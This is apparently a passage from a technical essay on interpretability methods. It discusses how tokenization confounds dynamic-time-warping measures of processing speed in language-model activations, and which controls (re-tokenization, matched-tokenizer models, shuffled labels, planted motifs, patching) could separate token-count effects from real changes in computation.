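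With either method, two tokenizations of the same text have the same length, because splitting a text differently doesn't change its characters. "Thanks for the help" takes 19 steps whether the model received four tokens or six. The warping path can then follow the diagonal, and the false slope of 3 over "thanks" disappears.

The vectors can still differ, though. Take the constructed example again, in which prompt B splits prompt A's second word into three tokens. Suppose every word has six letters, B's second word splits into pieces of three, one and two letters, and the researcher holds each state and ignores spaces. The DTW distances from A are:

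| Compared with A | Token axis | Character axis |
|---|---|---|
| B, state held | 0 | 0 |
| B, word assembled | 3 | 7 |
| C, different computation | 1 | 6 |

C still ranks ahead of the assembled version of B, because the states at the unfinished pieces remain in the sequence and now count once per letter. If the pieces had one, one and four letters, B's distance would be 3 and B would rank first, so the ranking depends on where the tokenizer cuts the word.

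Interpolation also makes changes in activation appear to start too early. For example, it assigns a quarter of a change to the third letter of a twelve-letter token, even though the model computed that change from the whole token.

### Spelling length becomes a false tempo

A character axis works best when both recordings are of the same text. With different texts, it creates a new confound. For example, if every word is a single token, "the job stopped" and "the construction stopped" both have three steps on the token axis, and the path has a slope of 1. On the character axis, leaving out spaces, "job" takes three steps and "construction" takes twelve, so the model appears to run at a quarter of the speed on the longer word, although it processed one token in each case.

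Counting characters instead of tokens can introduce more false tempo differences than it removes, because most English words in ordinary text are single tokens. It also widens the gap between numbers written in digits and in words. "12345" has five characters and "twelve thousand three hundred and forty-five" has 44, a ratio of nearly nine. The ratio in tokens is four if the digits are grouped in threes.

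Bytes, the units in which computers store text, add a further distortion between languages. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, while a Bengali or common Chinese character takes three.

Repeating a vector doesn't add measurements either. "Thanks for the help" still provides only four vectors per layer in its canonical form, so a statistical test that treated the 19 steps as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. A motif search would also favour long words. Two occurrences of a twelve-letter word with the same vector produce 144 pairs of identical steps, compared with nine for a three-letter word. Within such a block, many paths score equally well, so their slopes have no meaning.

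Jain's method of collapsing repeated states would remove these copies, but it would also return the sequence to roughly one step per token, which defeats the purpose of spreading the vectors.

### Do models keep track of characters?

A character axis would be easier to justify if models kept track of characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does so in at least one task. They rewrapped prose so that no line exceeded a fixed width, using widths from 15 to 150 characters. To predict the next line break, the model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. By the third line, it predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

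A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 (the second layer) explained 98.5% of the variance in the number of characters since the last line break. A more detailed set of probes had a typical error of about five characters. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 formed a curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this count. Removing the six-dimensional part had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, where the line had reached 42 characters, replacing the activations for that count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

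The model seems to estimate the character count from tokens rather than count characters one by one. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the number of tokens since the last line break, multiply it by an average token length of about four characters, and adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five first-layer heads predicted the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97.

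The character count therefore starts from a token count. Splitting "thanks" into three tokens would raise the first part of the estimate from 4 to 12 characters, although the word has six. The adjustment would then have to correct the error. Gurnee and colleagues did not test split words, so it is unknown how well the adjustment would work.

They did find that other text can disrupt the count. Inserting "@@", which marks a position in some records of code changes, drew attention away from the previous line break and made the model less likely to predict another, even though the line length was unchanged.

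These results show that a model can represent character position, but not that its other computations advance one character at a time. The count also restarts at each line break. The tokenizer's offsets are a better source for a character axis because they are exact, whereas the probes are typically off by about the length of a word.

### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes directly computes a vector for each byte, so the researcher doesn't need to repeat or interpolate anything. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces such a model, H-Net. A small encoder processes the bytes, a routing module groups them into chunks, and a larger main network processes one vector per chunk. The model then expands the results back to one vector per byte and passes these vectors through a small decoder.

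The routing module places boundaries where neighbouring vectors differ. Its boundary score at byte t is

p(t) = ½ × [1 − cos(q(t), k(t − 1))]

where q(t) and k(t − 1) are learned transformations of the encoder's vectors at that byte and the one before, and cos is cosine similarity. A new chunk starts when the score is at least 0.5, which means that the similarity is zero or negative.

H-Net's chunks average 4.5 to 5 bytes, close to the length of BPE tokens. With one level of chunking, H-Net performed as well as a strong BPE-based model at sizes above one billion parameters, and it was much more robust to altered text.

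However, the byte axis covers only the small encoder and decoder. Most of the parameters are in the main network, whose steps are again chunks of varying length. H-Net's chunk boundaries also depend on context, so unlike most tokenizers, it can split an identically written word differently from one sentence to the next. This would make the confound harder to predict from the text.

H-Net keeps the vector at the first byte of each chunk and discards the chunk's other vectors. Because the encoder processes bytes in order, that vector can reflect the whole previous chunk but only one byte of its own. Treating it as a summary of its own chunk would therefore be off by about one chunk.

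H-Net can also stack several levels of chunking. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives the example of two levels that each shorten the sequence threefold, for about ninefold compression overall. The same text then has three possible axes within one model, and a tempo measured on one may not hold on the others.

### Spans with the same role

Instead of using smaller units, one can label longer stretches of text by their role. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) does this to find circuits, the small sets of components and connections that a model uses to perform a task. Earlier automatic methods combined each connection's importance across all token positions, so a positive effect at one position could cancel out a negative effect at another. A connection with small effects at many positions could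 also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

Both problems were common. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the list of the most important 1% of connections changed by 17.1% depending on whether effects could cancel across positions. Using the same method on different samples of prompts changed the list by only 3.9%.

Scoring each position separately avoids these problems, but combining scores over many prompts requires matching positions across prompts. Haklay and colleagues therefore introduced the dataset schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover every prompt in a dataset. For example, "war" is the subject in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and "Black Plague" can fill the same role in another prompt, although it has more tokens.

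To calculate the importance of a connection between two spans, they add the scores of all the token-level connections between them and average the total over the prompts:

g(e) = (1 / |D|) Σₓ Σₑ′ gₓ(e′)

Here D is the set of prompts, e is a connection between spans, and e′ runs over the matching connections between tokens in prompt x. Token counts can still affect this score, because a connection from a two-token span to a three-token span covers six pairs of positions, while one between single-token spans covers one. Positive and negative scores within a span can also cancel.

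Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the schemas. It received three groups of five prompts, proposed a schema for each group, and then combined the three proposals into one. In some runs it also received a mask marking the tokens that most influenced the studied model's answers. It then assigned each prompt's tokens to spans.

Haklay and colleagues did three runs for each setting and used the best one for their main results. In these best runs, 92.4% to 100% of the labelled prompts followed the required format, with every token in one span and the spans in the right order, and a human annotator agreed with 81.5% to 100% of the labels. In one of the other runs, only 48.1% of prompts followed the format.

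### How well did the spans work?

Haklay and colleagues tested three tasks:

| Task | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (Mary) | GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" (a number above 41) | GPT-2 small |
| Winobias | Which profession a pronoun refers to, where stereotypes suggest the wrong one | Llama-3-8B |

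They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. Their main measure, hard faithfulness, is how often the circuit alone predicts the same next token as the full model. Circuits that distinguished positions reached high faithfulness with far fewer connections than circuits that didn't, and with orders of magnitude fewer on the greater-than task.

Schemas written with the mask did as well as human ones, and sometimes slightly better. The greater-than task suggests why the mask helped. The human and masked schemas both split the first year into its first two digits and its last two. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span, which is sensible for a reader but combines positions that the model uses differently. Small circuits based on that schema were less faithful.

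Labels also can't correct for a tokenizer split that changes the model's behaviour. Haklay and colleagues left Llama-3-8B out of the greater-than task because it scored 0%, compared with 100% for GPT-2 small. Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, but the prompts end with two digits. The model had presumably never seen two two-digit tokens in a row, and it produced spaces instead of a number. Labelling both positions as part of a year would match them, but the computations would still differ.

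### Using spans in a motif search

To use a schema in a motif search, a researcher would reduce each span to one vector, with the same choices as when pooling a word's tokens. The human schema for indirect object identification has nine spans:

When / Mary / and / John / went / to the store, / John / gave a drink / to

Every prompt with this structure then has nine steps in the same order, even if its names are rare and its actions take more words. Matching steps always have the same role, so the researcher can compare them without warping.

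The drawback is that the schema determines most of the alignment in advance. It gives every prompt nine steps, so this axis can't reveal a difference in overall tempo. A researcher could still search for recurrence between different roles, such as whether the states at the first "John" return at the second, or whether part of one task's sequence appears in another task. Another option is to keep the tokens and let DTW warp only within matching spans. A name split into several tokens could then affect the path only inside its own span, but the slopes there would still depend on token counts.

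Schemas suit templated tasks because they require the same spans in the same order. Even a small change can break a schema, and Haklay and colleagues had to write a separate one when the indirect object came second instead of first. Putting both names in one span would have covered both orders but mixed the names' signals.

Open text varies far more. A news article and a recipe have no shared list of roles that covers every word. A researcher could use looser units, such as clauses or events, and there is some reason to try this because later layers are sensitive to sentence boundaries. But someone would have to decide what counts as an event. If one labelling run counts "went to the shop and bought milk" as one event and another counts it as two, the measured tempo doubles even though the model hasn't changed. Haklay and colleagues point out that there is no single correct schema to check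 such choices against.

### Units found in the activations

A researcher can also look for units in the activations instead of taking them from the text. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways to do this, and a later paper, *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), adds experiments and comparisons. In this work, a "chunk" is a recurring pattern of activity, either a single state or a sequence of states.

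Discrete sequence chunking groups each neuron's values into numbered clusters, so the network's state at each step becomes a string of numbers. It then merges strings that often occur next to each other, as BPE does with characters. Of the three methods, this is the closest to motif discovery, because its chunks can span several steps.

Wu and colleagues used it on small recurrent networks, which update a single state as they read a sequence. They trained a network with 12 hidden units on text in which "ABCD" appeared among many Es. The resulting strings identified the current letter perfectly on test data. In one sample, A, B, C and D each had one string and E had twelve, probably because the network distinguished Es in different contexts.

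This method isn't warping-invariant, because it merges exact strings, so it would probably learn separate chunks for split and whole words.

Population averaging starts from a known word. It averages the activations wherever the word occurs and keeps the neurons whose values stay close to that average. A new vector h counts as an occurrence if

‖h − h̄‖² / d ≤ Δ

where h and the average h̄ include only the selected neurons, d is the total number of neurons, and Δ is the largest deviation in the training text. For a word with several tokens, Wu and colleagues use only the vector at the last token, as a researcher might on a word axis.

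They tested this in Llama-3-8B with "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake". In a plot of 50 neurons, the activations for two differently tokenized occurrences of "cheese" looked more like each other than like those for "ingredient". The chunks detected the three words with few false alarms across all layers, and generally did better than individual features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The scores combine different tokenizations of each word, so they don't show whether occurrences split into several tokens were harder to detect.

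Averaging also worked for a more abstract unit. Wu and colleagues recorded activations at the ends of sentences in 20 stories with the same outline, in which someone visits a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. The resulting chunks appeared in new stories with that outline but not in stories without it. A set of these chunks could mark the stages of a story on an axis, but only for outlines the researcher already knows to look for.

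Unsupervised chunk discovery learns a dictionary of vectors so that each activation is close to at least one entry, and it doesn't require known words. Wu and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,000 entries for each layer of Llama-3-8B on Jane Austen's *Emma*. Some entries corresponded closely to parts of speech, such as possessive nouns. But each entry describes one token position, and they left chunks of several tokens to future work. A word split into three tokens could therefore receive three different entries, so the dictionary doesn't remove the confound by itself.

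### The risk of circularity

Deriving units from activations and then searching the same activations for patterns can be circular, because the method that creates the units may also create the patterns.

Suppose a model's state drifts steadily from 0 to 2, with no separate stages. One run takes six steps (0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2) and another takes eleven, moving by 0.2 each time. A researcher replaces every state with the nearest entry in a dictionary containing 0, 1 and 2, and then merges repeats. Both runs become (0, 1, 2), so they seem to pass through the same three stages at different speeds. The runs do differ in speed, but their apparent stages come from the dictionary, and adding 0.5 and 1.5 to it would give both runs five stages.

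Circularity can also hide differences in speed. If the researcher starts a new segment whenever the state has moved by a fixed amount, every segment will contain about the same amount of change. The state will then seem to move at a steady pace along the new axis, no matter how unevenly it moved from token to token.

This approach also may not remove token-count effects. In the assembled version of B, every state differs from the one before it. A rule that starts a new segment at each large change could therefore give B six segments and A four, matching their token counts. H-Net's routing rule places boundaries where neighbouring vectors differ, so using its chunks as evidence that the model processes text in distinct units carries a similar risk.

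In the chunking experiments, Wu and colleagues partly guarded against this by setting the thresholds for population averaging on one text and testing them on another. But for the three food words, both texts were about how cheese and cake combine to make cheesecake, and they shared many phrases. Success on the second text is therefore weak evidence of how well the chunks would work on a different subject.

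Wu and colleagues also compared trained recurrent networks with untrained ones. They found chunks in both, presumably because repeated input produces repeated states even without learning. Recurring chunks are therefore weak evidence of a learned computation unless the trained network differs from an untrained one. The trained networks had more kinds of chunk, and their activity divided into about as many chunks as the text had words. However, they warn that some of the extra chunks could come from using too many clusters.

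Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Wu and colleagues set the selected neurons in Llama-3-8B to their average values for "cheese" or "cake", the model tended to write about that subject. The states therefore affect the output and aren't just a product of averaging. But this doesn't test where one unit ends and the next begins, and an axis requires those boundaries.

Haklay and colleagues' mask also used information from the model under study, but they judged the resulting circuits by the circuits' predictions on separate prompts. Choosing convenient spans can't guarantee success on that test. A motif search needs a similarly independent test, such as checking whether the motifs predict the model's answers on new prompts. Finding the units in one layer and searching for motifs in the next isn't independent enough, because much of a layer's pattern carries forward.

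## How can a study separate token-count effects from changes in computational speed?

Suppose a motif search matches 8 tokens in one prompt with 14 tokens in another. The tempo on the token axis is 14/8, or 1.75. The number of tokens in a stretch equals its number of words multiplied by its fertility, so

token ratio = word ratio × fertility ratio

If the two stretches have 7 and 10 words, the word ratio is 10/7, or 1.43. Fertility rises from 8/7 to 14/10 tokens per word, a ratio of 1.225. Multiplying the two ratios gives the tempo, 1.75. Their logarithms add up to the log tempo, so word count accounts for about 64% of it and fertility for the other 36%.

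This identity about counts holds for any two stretches of text, even unrelated ones, so it doesn't show what caused the difference. If the model used the extra tokens for real work, part of the 1.225 reflects a change in the computation. But the three extra words could just as well be padding, during which the model's state hardly changed. The identity also takes the ends of each stretch as given, although token counts may have caused the search to misplace them. Finding the cause requires controls, each of which can fail in a different way.

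### Choosing the prompts

The simplest control is to match prompts on token count. Researchers who patch activations already do this, because they copy vectors between the same positions in different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) changes only a few words in each prompt and keeps the token length the same in all four of its tasks. Haklay and colleagues use "full alignment" to mean that each position has the same role in every prompt. In partial alignment, only certain positions correspond, such as five single-token roles that earlier researchers chose by hand in the indirect-object task, and the text between those positions can still differ in token count.

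Matching only the total token counts can hide a real difference. If two stretches both have 12 tokens, but one has 10 words and the other has 8, the path's overall slope is 1 because the second stretch's higher fertility (tokens per word) offsets its lower word count. A researcher should therefore match both words and tokens, preferably word by word. Token boundaries can still fall in different places, as in the digit-grouping experiment.

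A study can use only single-token words, as Skrill and Norman-Haignere did, so that fertility is 1 everywhere. Counting by token is then the same as counting by word, apart from punctuation, and split words can't explain any remaining change in tempo.

Using only single-token words restricts a study mostly to common words. If a model works more slowly on unfamiliar names, this control removes that effect along with the confound. A null result would apply only to common vocabulary.

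### Re-tokenizing the same string

A researcher can run the same string twice, once with its canonical tokens and once with another valid split. Because the words are identical, the word ratio is exactly 1 and the token ratio comes entirely from fertility, the number of tokens per word. If the search still finds the motif and the alignment path's slope at each word equals the number of tokens in that word, the apparent slowing is a token-count effect. If the search no longer finds the motif, the new split has changed the model's states by more than the search's tolerance.

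Kanishk Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, argue that re-tokenizing a prompt is a cleaner test than rewording it or adding typos, because the text stays the same byte for byte. At checkpoints throughout OLMo-2-7B's training, they measured how far re-tokenizing programming prompts moved the vector at each prompt's last token. In early and middle layers, the displacement shrank as training went on but didn't vanish.

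The average displacement grew in the final layer. The study's "final layer" differs from the layer before it only by a normalization step, which rescales the vector, so some of that growth may be a change of scale. Steger and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling every vector to length 1 before measuring distances. Both studies looked at a single vector per text or word, so neither can show whether the model went through the same stages to reach that vector.

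The main drawback of this control is that forced splits are unfamiliar to the model. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama on word puzzles using canonical tokens, and it scored 94.0% when tested with canonical tokens. Random splits lowered its score by 29.8 points, and splits chosen to mislead it lowered the score to 6.1%. The drops were smaller on ordinary benchmarks, where an eight-billion-parameter Llama fell from 78.1% to 71.3% on school science questions and from 81.4% to 79.5% on questions about everyday physical tasks.

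A motif could therefore disappear because the split is strange rather than because the text has more tokens. Researchers can check this by adding a third version of the text that moves the token boundaries but keeps the original number of tokens. If the motif disappears there too, the extra tokens can't be the only reason.

Another way is to control how many tokens are added. Zheng and colleagues draw splits at random by building a tree of all the ways to divide a token, then choosing each branch in proportion to the number of complete splits beyond it. If there are two options for the first piece, and one leads to a single complete split while the other leads to three, they choose the former a quarter of the time. Steger and colleagues adapted this so that the researcher also sets the number of pieces. A simpler method, which repeatedly cuts one piece in two, misses some splits. In their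 example vocabulary, it can't divide "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" because neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token.

A researcher who can control how many tokens each word is split into can add one token to each chosen word in the first run and two in the next. If the effect comes only from token count, the slope should rise with the number of tokens added.

It may also help to set aside splits that the model assembles badly, such as "advance" plus "d". Busigin and Pinter found a direction in Llama 2-7B's early activations that separates good splits from bad ones. In natural sentences, it ranked a good split above a bad one 97% of the time. Filtering this way selects splits for their resemblance to the whole word, so a search on the remaining words would show what happens when assembly succeeds but would underestimate how often the search fails in general.

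### Using models that differ only in their tokenizers

A study can avoid forced splits by comparing matched models that differ only in their tokenizers. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen such models of about one billion parameters, with the same architecture, the same mix of training data and the same starting values for any tokens they share. The same name may take one token in one model and three in another, and each split is canonical for its model.

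Vectors from two separately trained models aren't directly comparable, so the researcher would compare tempos instead. For a given pair of prompts, they would check whether the tempo changes from model to model in line with the fertility ratio.

The models aren't perfectly matched, because those that split text more finely trained on less of it. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, which was roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the model that reads bytes and 471 for the one with Gemma-2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues kept the number of tokens equal because training on equal amounts of text would have taken a different number of steps for each model.

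The models also differ in ability. On an English analogy test in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), where guessing would score 0.25, twelve of the models scored between 0.75 and 0.82. The TokenMonster-tokenizer model scored 0.70 and the BERT-tokenizer model scored 0.36. On a harder set of tasks, the BERT-tokenizer model was close to the others, so its weakness depends on the task. A researcher should check each model on the task under study before comparing tempos.

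### Regression and shuffled labels

If the prompts have to vary, a researcher can adjust for fertility (tokens per word) afterwards. Regressing overall token tempo on both the word ratio and the fertility ratio is uninformative, however, because token tempo is the product of the two. In logarithms, the fit is perfect and both coefficients equal 1, regardless of how the model behaved.

The local slope of the warping path is more informative. For each pair of words that the path matches, the researcher could fit

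log s = β log(n₂ / n₁) + γ (f₂ − f₁) + error

where s is the slope over that pair, n₁ and n₂ are the words' token counts, and f₁ and f₂ are the logarithms of their frequencies in ordinary text. If β is close to 1 and little variation remains, the slopes contain almost nothing but token counts. Any remaining pattern might be a real change of pace.

The regression can't separate the effects of token count and rarity when the two are too strongly correlated. A model that is truly slower on rare words would produce steeper slopes at words with many tokens, and β could absorb this real effect. Matched models help here too, because a word's token count varies between them while its frequency stays the same.

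To test separately whether the motifs group prompts by tokenization, a researcher can use shuffled labels as a baseline. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "split" and "whole" to the prompts many times and records how often the groups match the shuffled labels as well as they matched the original ones. When Busigin and Pinter checked their probe this way, its performance dropped to chance.

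The test needs enough prompts to make a chance match unlikely. In the earlier constructed example, the search divided four prompts exactly by tokenization, but four prompts can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so chance would produce that result a third of the time. Ten prompts can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so chance would produce an exact match only 1 time in 126.

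Shuffling labels freely across prompts also breaks the link between token count and everything that varies with it, including word rarity and topic. A low p-value would then show only that the groups are related to some property of the prompts with split words, not necessarily token count. If every string appears in both a canonical and a re-tokenized version, the researcher can instead swap labels within each pair, where the wording is the same and only the tokenization differs.

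### Planting known motifs

All of these controls depend on the search being able to find a motif. A researcher can test this by hiding known motifs in a longer sequence and counting how many the search recovers.

Many studies have planted motifs in a random walk, a series that drifts by random steps. Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues (2024) showed in *Quantitative Evaluation of Motif Sets in Time Series* that this background makes the task too easy. Their simple program, which detects the random walk and returns whatever is left without comparing any two stretches, achieved an average F1 score of 0.98.

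Their own benchmark joins real recordings end to end. In a sequence such as ACAFBDAEB, A and B are the motifs, and a recording used only once separates each occurrence from the next. Without these separators, a sequence like ABCFABDE would contain AB as an unplanned motif.

A researcher could do the same with stretches of activations from separate prompts, but the joins would be abrupt and a search might detect them. If every stretch came from the start of its prompt, the search might also match them because of that shared position, so it would be better to cut them from varied positions in longer texts.

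### Scoring the results

Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues score a search in three steps. First, they compare each found stretch with each true one by dividing the length they share by the total length they cover together. The two match if this ratio is above 0.5. True stretches don't overlap one another, so a found stretch can match at most one of them.

Second, they pair whole sets of found motifs with whole sets of true ones, choosing the pairing that gives the most matches. In one of their examples, the search returned three sets when there were only two:

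| | Found set 1 | Found set 2 | Found set 3 | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True set 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True set 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Matches no true stretch | 0 | 2 | 2 | |

The best pairing matches found set 1 with true set 1 and found set 3 with true set 2, for 9 correct stretches. Third, they calculate precision, the share of found stretches that are correct, and recall, the share of true stretches that the search found. There are 12 true stretches, so recall is 9/12, or 0.75. Found sets 1 and 3 also contain 12 stretches in total, so precision is 0.75. F1, which combines precision and recall, is also 0.75.

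Found set 2 has no partner, and the user decides whether to count it as an error. Counting it lowers precision to 9/15 and F1 to 0.67. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues allow users to ignore such sets because they may be real patterns that nobody was looking for, such as the calibration signal in a heart recording. In a study of token counts, it is safer to count them, because an extra set might be split words that the search grouped together.

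The axis used for scoring can also change the result. Suppose a true stretch has eight words and the search finds five of them. The overlap in words is 5/8, which counts as a match. If those five words take one token each and the other three take seven tokens in total, the overlap in tokens is 5/12, which counts as a miss. A study that compares several axes should convert every result to words before scoring it.

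Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues compared eleven search methods on 14 datasets. LoCoMotif, which the same group developed, came first, mainly because of its higher precision. *Steering the LoCoMotif* later used the same benchmark and F1 score. The ranking may not carry over to activations, because the benchmark includes only datasets whose classes are easy to tell apart without labels, and nobody knows whether stretches of a model's computation are as easy to tell apart.

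The most useful figure for the token-count question is the difference in recall between planted occurrences with equal fertility and those with unequal fertility. The researcher should first tune the search's settings on separate sequences, as the benchmark does, because otherwise the tolerance may be fitted to the test.

### Patching between matched positions

A DTW match shows only that two states have close enough vectors. Patching can test whether the states serve the same function. The researcher takes two prompts that need the same procedure but have different answers, copies a vector from one prompt into the matched position in the other, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If both prompts had the same answer, the patch would appear to succeed even if the vector had no effect.

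The test needs comparison patches from an unmatched position and from an unrelated prompt, much like Busigin and Pinter's check with ordinary word pairs.

Patching is harder when the alignment path matches three positions in one run to one in the other. The last-subword position is the natural choice, but a failed patch there doesn't prove that the three positions together do different work from the one they match. In GPT-2, copying from position 14 to position 8 may also copy the wrong position vector. A successful patch doesn't show whether the runs compute at the same speed, because two runs can do the same work at different speeds.

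### A proposed study

No published study appears to have carried out the design proposed here. It would test whether models take longer to locate obscure towns than famous ones, or whether the obscure names just have more tokens.

The prompts would all use one sentence, such as "The new mayor of [town] has said that most people who live there speak", which each model would complete with a language. The study would fill the gap with about 400 one-word town names, half of them common in the models' training text and half rare. Every other word in the sentence should be a single token in every model. The analysis would keep a town, whether common or rare, only if every model gives the right language for it.

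**Models and layers.** The researcher would check that about six TokSuite models can do the task, then use them to get different token counts for the same names. In each model, the researcher would record activations at about a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, leaving out any layer where the model hasn't yet combined each name's tokens. The researcher would use OLMo-2-7B-Instruct for forced splits, with each name in four versions: the canonical split, one extra token, two extra tokens, and the canonical number of tokens with different boundaries. The last version is possible only for names that have at least two tokens in the canonical split.

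The study needs a measure of progress that doesn't come from dynamic time warping (DTW). A linear probe trained on other towns could identify the language from the vector at each word. The delay is the number of words after the town's name before the probe first identifies the language correctly. The researcher would also run DTW between prompts twice, once over tokens and once over words, with each word represented by the vector at its last subword, and check which slopes agree with the delays.

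For town i in model m, the delay could be modelled as

delay(i, m) = town(i) + model(m) + β × tokens(i, m)

The town term covers everything about a town that is the same in every model, including how often the training text mentions it. The model term covers overall differences between models. β is the extra delay, in words, for each additional token in the same town's name. These are the results that would favour each explanation:

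| Explanation | Obscure towns compared with famous ones | Same town with more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure names just have more tokens | Same delay in words; steeper slope on the token axis only | No extra delay in words |
| The model is slower to place obscure towns | Longer delay in words, even with equal token counts | No extra delay in words |
| Splitting a name slows the model down | Longer delay only where the obscure names have more tokens | Delay grows with each token, and moved boundaries alone don't cause it |

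If more than one explanation is true, the town terms and β would both differ from zero. β could also be misleading, because a model whose tokenizer keeps a town's name whole may have learned more about that town. The forced splits guard against this, since what OLMo learned about a town in training is the same in all four versions.

Before interpreting any tempo, the researcher should insert segments from these prompts into longer sequences and confirm that the search finds the segments with equal token counts. Patching activations at the matched positions between prompts about towns with different languages would then test whether those positions carry the information that determines the answer.

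The delay could also be zero for every town, because a model might identify the language at the last token of the town's name. Any difference between famous and obscure towns would then be in how many layers the model needs, and a search along the tokens couldn't find it.
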